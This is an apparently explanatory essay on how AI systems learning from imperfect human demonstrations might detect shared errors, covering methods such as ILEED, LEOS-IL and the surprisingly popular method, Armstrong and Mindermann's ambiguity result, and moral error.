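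In one simulated task, an agent had to avoid moving obstacles. With one nearly perfect demonstrator and nine who acted almost at random, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for plain behavioural cloning. But ILEED also earned more when all ten demonstrators were nearly perfect (0.94 compared with 0.63), so finding the good demonstrator cannot explain the whole advantage. With three simulated specialists who each knew one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the others, ILEED earned 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best specialist.

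The gains from human data were smaller. Beliaev and colleagues used Robomimic's recordings of six operators of mixed skill guiding a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of operators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time and the best cloning method 61.6%. With all six operators together, both succeeded 78.0% of the time. The researchers also divided chess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED their endgames without the ratings. Its estimates of expertise ranked the five groups correctly, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest.

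ILEED's formula treats every departure from the good policy as random, so it cannot represent a mistake that many people make in the same way. If it learned from the ten people with 100 yes/no questions, and gave each person a single level of expertise, the best fit would give the seven an expertise of 1 and the three an expertise of 0.2. The policy would then answer every disputed question wrong, whereas plain cloning with sampling would be right on 30% of them. With ten possible actions instead of two, random guessing would explain the three people's answers very poorly, so the best fit would give everyone the same expertise and keep the 70–30 split, though greedy choice would still pick the error.

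#### Shared faults in different proportions

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced random errors with shared ones. In their model, every action comes from either a good policy or a poor one. All demonstrators share both policies and differ only in how often they follow the good one, so good actions come disproportionately from the better demonstrators.

The LEOS-IL method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator supplied each action. A formula can convert these predictions into the probability that the action was good, but it needs the demonstrators' skill levels, which are unknown. The method therefore starts with random skill levels, scores the actions with the formula, re-estimates each demonstrator's skill as the share of their actions that score above 0.5, and repeats the last two steps. The learner then trains in a simulator, with the scores as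 its reward.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies learning to move. Six artificial demonstrators mixed actions from a fully trained program with actions from a half-trained one. In one test, between 10% and 90% of each demonstrator's actions were good, and in the other only 5% to 15% were. The table gives average rewards.

| Body | Good program | Poor program | ILEED, 10–90% good | LEOS-IL, 10–90% good | ILEED, 5–15% good | LEOS-IL, 5–15% good |
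|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 1,377 | 5,932 |
| Half-cheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 3,768 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 17 | 305 | 34 | 195 |
| Walker | 5,639 | 554 | 440 | 3,959 | 605 | 2,962 |

So a learner can sometimes avoid a fault that accounts for nine tenths of the demonstrated actions. Part of LEOS-IL's lead over ILEED comes from practice in the simulator, which ILEED doesn't use. Pan and colleagues also gave the program a rough estimate of how much of the data was good, which developers with unlabelled data would not know. When the estimate was 20% instead of the true 10%, the ant's reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757, though estimates that were too low did much less harm.

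The method separates the actions into two groups but can get them the wrong way round, so that the worst demonstrator seems the best. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check a few actions and swap the groups if necessary. They used five checks in the main experiments, but a single check worked about as well.

The expert could also settle the dispute among the ten people by checking just one of the 40 disputed questions, provided that the same camp is right on all of them. Checking one of the other 60 would not help, because both camps gave the same answer. The method also needs demonstrators who differ in how often they make the error. If they all made it equally often, knowing who took an action would not help us tell whether it was good.

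### Asking people what others will answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to overrule a mistaken majority using only one question and no expert. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who answered no probably knew this.

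The researchers also asked everyone to predict how others would answer. People who said "yes" expected nearly everybody to agree with them, while those who said "no" expected to be in the minority. As a result, the average prediction for "yes" was higher than its actual share of the vote, and "no" got more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues call such an answer "surprisingly popular" and choose it.

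If everyone made predictions of this kind, the method would select the answer given by the three people who know better. Suppose the seven who answer "yes" predict 90% "yes" votes, and the three who answer "no" predict 75%. The average prediction is 85.5%, but only 70% vote "yes", so "no" is surprisingly popular.

Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't reliably do the same, because people on both sides of the Philadelphia question were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence can be insufficient even for perfectly rational people. They compare an idealised version of the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

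| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Share who would vote yes if yes were true | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would vote yes if no were true | 67% | 17% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right. The predictions differ because people know how others tend to vote on questions like these. The two-thirds vote for yes was lower than predicted on the Philadelphia question and higher than predicted on the Columbia question.

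Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, most people predicted that others' answers would split almost evenly, so their predictions gave the method little information. The art study shows how a majority vote can miss what a minority knows. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for each of them. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

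In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec contrasts this approach with the usual view that errors are noise. Some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups, and people can reflect on which kind they have. The approach fails if nobody has the evidence or if the available evidence is misleading.

Ordinary demonstrations don't contain the predictions that the surprisingly popular method needs. A driving log records that a car rolled through a junction, but not how many other drivers the person driving thinks would do the same. A chess database records moves, but not how popular players expect them to be. Collecting predictions afterwards can be laborious. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, and directly extending the method to rankings would require a predicted share for each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore asks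 people only for rankings instead of shares, but it still needs a prediction as well as a vote.

Written text is a partial exception. A writer who begins "contrary to popular belief" gives an answer and predicts that most people would give a different one. A language model could in principle learn that claims introduced this way are right more often than their popularity suggests. But people also introduce conspiracy theories this way, so the phrase is weaker evidence than a prediction from everyone who voted.

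### One behaviour, two explanations

All these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. Dawid and Skene assume independent errors, ILEED assumes random ones, and the surprisingly popular method assumes that the people with better evidence know how the others will vote. Better data can't always replace such assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even an exact record of what a person would do in every situation doesn't reveal which of their actions are mistakes.

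Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour by a goal and a "planner", the process that turns the goal into actions, including all its biases. A chess player who leaves a queen to be captured may want to win but have overlooked the threat, or may be a skilful player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal. One such planner ignores the goal and always produces the behaviour.

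Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person has no goal, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they pursue it perfectly.
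- The person's only goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they always choose the worst action.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain little more than that. A sensible explanation needs more because it has to describe how strong each bias is, for instance that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

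Every sensible explanation of someone's behavior also has an opposite that is about equally simple, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged. Someone who wants to win and plays fairly well acts the same as someone who wants to lose and is fairly bad at losing. LEOS-IL has a similar ambiguity when it confuses the best demonstrator with the worst, which the demonstrations cannot resolve either.

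The results hold only for programming languages that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign, because the length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and call this a conjecture. They conclude that finding people's goals takes some "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err, but they don't conclude that it is hopeless.

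Pure imitation avoids the problem because a model can copy the lost queen without explaining it. The problem arises when developers want the model to leave out people's mistakes, since an action is a mistake only in relation to some goal. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in 2015 about what he called the easy version of the problem, in which the learner has unlimited computing power and complete data about a person's behaviour. Treating mistakes as noise removes the random errors, but to go much further, a learner needs a model of the mistakes themselves, which determines which parts of the person's behaviour to keep.

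### Regular errors and three replies

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argued that people who rate AI systems' answers make regular, predictable errors that can be described compactly. A model that learns faithfully from their ratings would then learn the errors too. This agrees with the experiments on false rules, where models learned a consistent error about as readily as the truth.

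One reply is that some people usually know the right answer even when most don't, and a language model can retain that minority's answers, as it can for many of the questions in TruthfulQA. Picking out those answers can take very little outside information. But this doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed yet.

People also contradict themselves. The football fans who bet too often on favourites gave unbiased answers when they estimated the difference in points. Many drivers who roll through stop signs would presumably say that the law requires a full stop. A learner that sees both what people do and what they say can tell that something is wrong, even if everyone behaves in the same way. But the contradiction doesn't show which to believe, since the driver may value the rule and follow it carelessly, or may just be reciting it without caring about it.

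A third reply is that people revise their judgments when they think again, so developers could train a model on the revised judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research that both supports and weakens this idea. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's preferences conflict with standard decision theory. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Their judgment may have improved, or they may have just followed the argument they were given. Other research found that people's statements about their values depended on the order of the questions.

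All three replies therefore need a normative assumption, for example that people know their goals better when they are calm than when they are in a hurry. Many such assumptions are hardly controversial, such as the assumption that beginners at chess don't want to lose their queens. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree when they judge each other to be irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. Text contains many examples of these judgments, such as apologies, corrections and regrets. If its developers are willing to assume that people mostly mean what they say, a model can learn from these examples what people regard as mistakes, but this doesn't cover the mistakes that people don't recognize.

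### Shared moral error

On moral questions, people disagree about the standard as well as the answers. For centuries, many societies treated slavery as normal. A model trained only on text from such a society would probably have defended it, and most people today would call that a serious error. But no experiment could have shown the writers of that text that they were wrong, as weighing the ox did for the people who guessed its weight.

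Each method for finding shared errors runs into this difficulty. Dawid and Skene's algorithm would have rated the early opponents of slavery as unreliable because they disagreed with the majority. Under Prelec and colleagues' method, their answer could have been surprisingly popular, because they knew they were in the minority. But members of an eccentric sect also know they are outnumbered, so their answer could be surprisingly popular too. Prelec and colleagues suggest using their method on questions that nobody can verify, such as legal disputes or artistic merit. However, its guarantee depends on the minority having evidence that others lack, and it isn't clear what counts as evidence for a moral claim.

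The writings of slaveholders who declared that all men are created equal contained obvious contradictions. A reader could resolve them by rejecting slavery or, as some defenders of slavery did, by denying that the principle applied to the people they enslaved, and logic alone doesn't rule out either one.

The philosopher John Rawls described a process called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. A model could try to predict where this process would lead. Armstrong and Mindermann mention it as one of several proposals for working out what people really want, and consider all of them underdefined and disputed. People who start from different judgments might also reach different results. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their own proof to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply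 what ought to be.

Whether shared moral errors can be found in the demonstrations depends on what morality is. If moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks, everyone could share a moral error that no record of human behaviour would reveal. If morality is whatever a society would accept after careful reflection, the society's text should contain at least some of what is needed to find its errors. Some moral differences may also be like the spellings "colour" and "color", with no error on either side. Developers have to take some position on this whether they train a model to correct people's moral views or to repeat them.

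### Signals from outside the demonstrations

For many other subjects, developers can get a standard from another source. The table shows which shared errors each source can correct and which problems it leaves unsolved.

| Source | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Results of games | Popular moves that lose more often | Differences too small to show up in the results |
| Proof checkers | Steps that don't follow from the axioms | Formal statements that don't match what the mathematician meant |
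| Tests of programs | Common bugs that make a test fail | Bugs that no test covers |
| Written rules | Widespread violations, such as rolling stops | Mistakes in the rules |
| Measured outcomes | Estimates that are regularly too high or too low | Judgments whose outcome nobody measures |
| An expert's checks | Confusion about which group of demonstrators is right | Errors that the expert shares |

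Game results can replace demonstrations altogether, as they did for AlphaGo Zero. Similarly, a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, rejects an invalid step even if every mathematician in the training data would have accepted it. But developers can't use either source to check whether they are pursuing the right goal. A program that learns only from wins might play in a way that people find unpleasant, and a valid proof may not interest anyone.

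Written rules are easier to apply to everyday behaviour, but they may contain an error shared by the people who wrote them, as with the kidney formula that adjusted for race. A model that follows such a rule exactly will repeat the error until somebody changes the rule.

Measured outcomes work best against the regular errors that worry Yudkowsky, because once researchers have measured an error that recurs in the same form, they can remove it everywhere. Laan and colleagues describe a study in which people forecast how much money films would earn. The crowd's average was too low for all the films, and the shortfall appeared larger for the more successful ones. The researchers measured this pattern on some films and used it to raise the forecasts for others, which made those forecasts considerably more accurate. They needed to know what the first films had earned to find the pattern.

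Finding a shared error can take many more checks than correcting it. If the error affects 2% of situations and nothing in the demonstrations indicates which ones, an expert has to check about 150 randomly chosen situations for a 95% chance of finding it. When some demonstrators disagree with the rest, the expert can start with the disputed cases.
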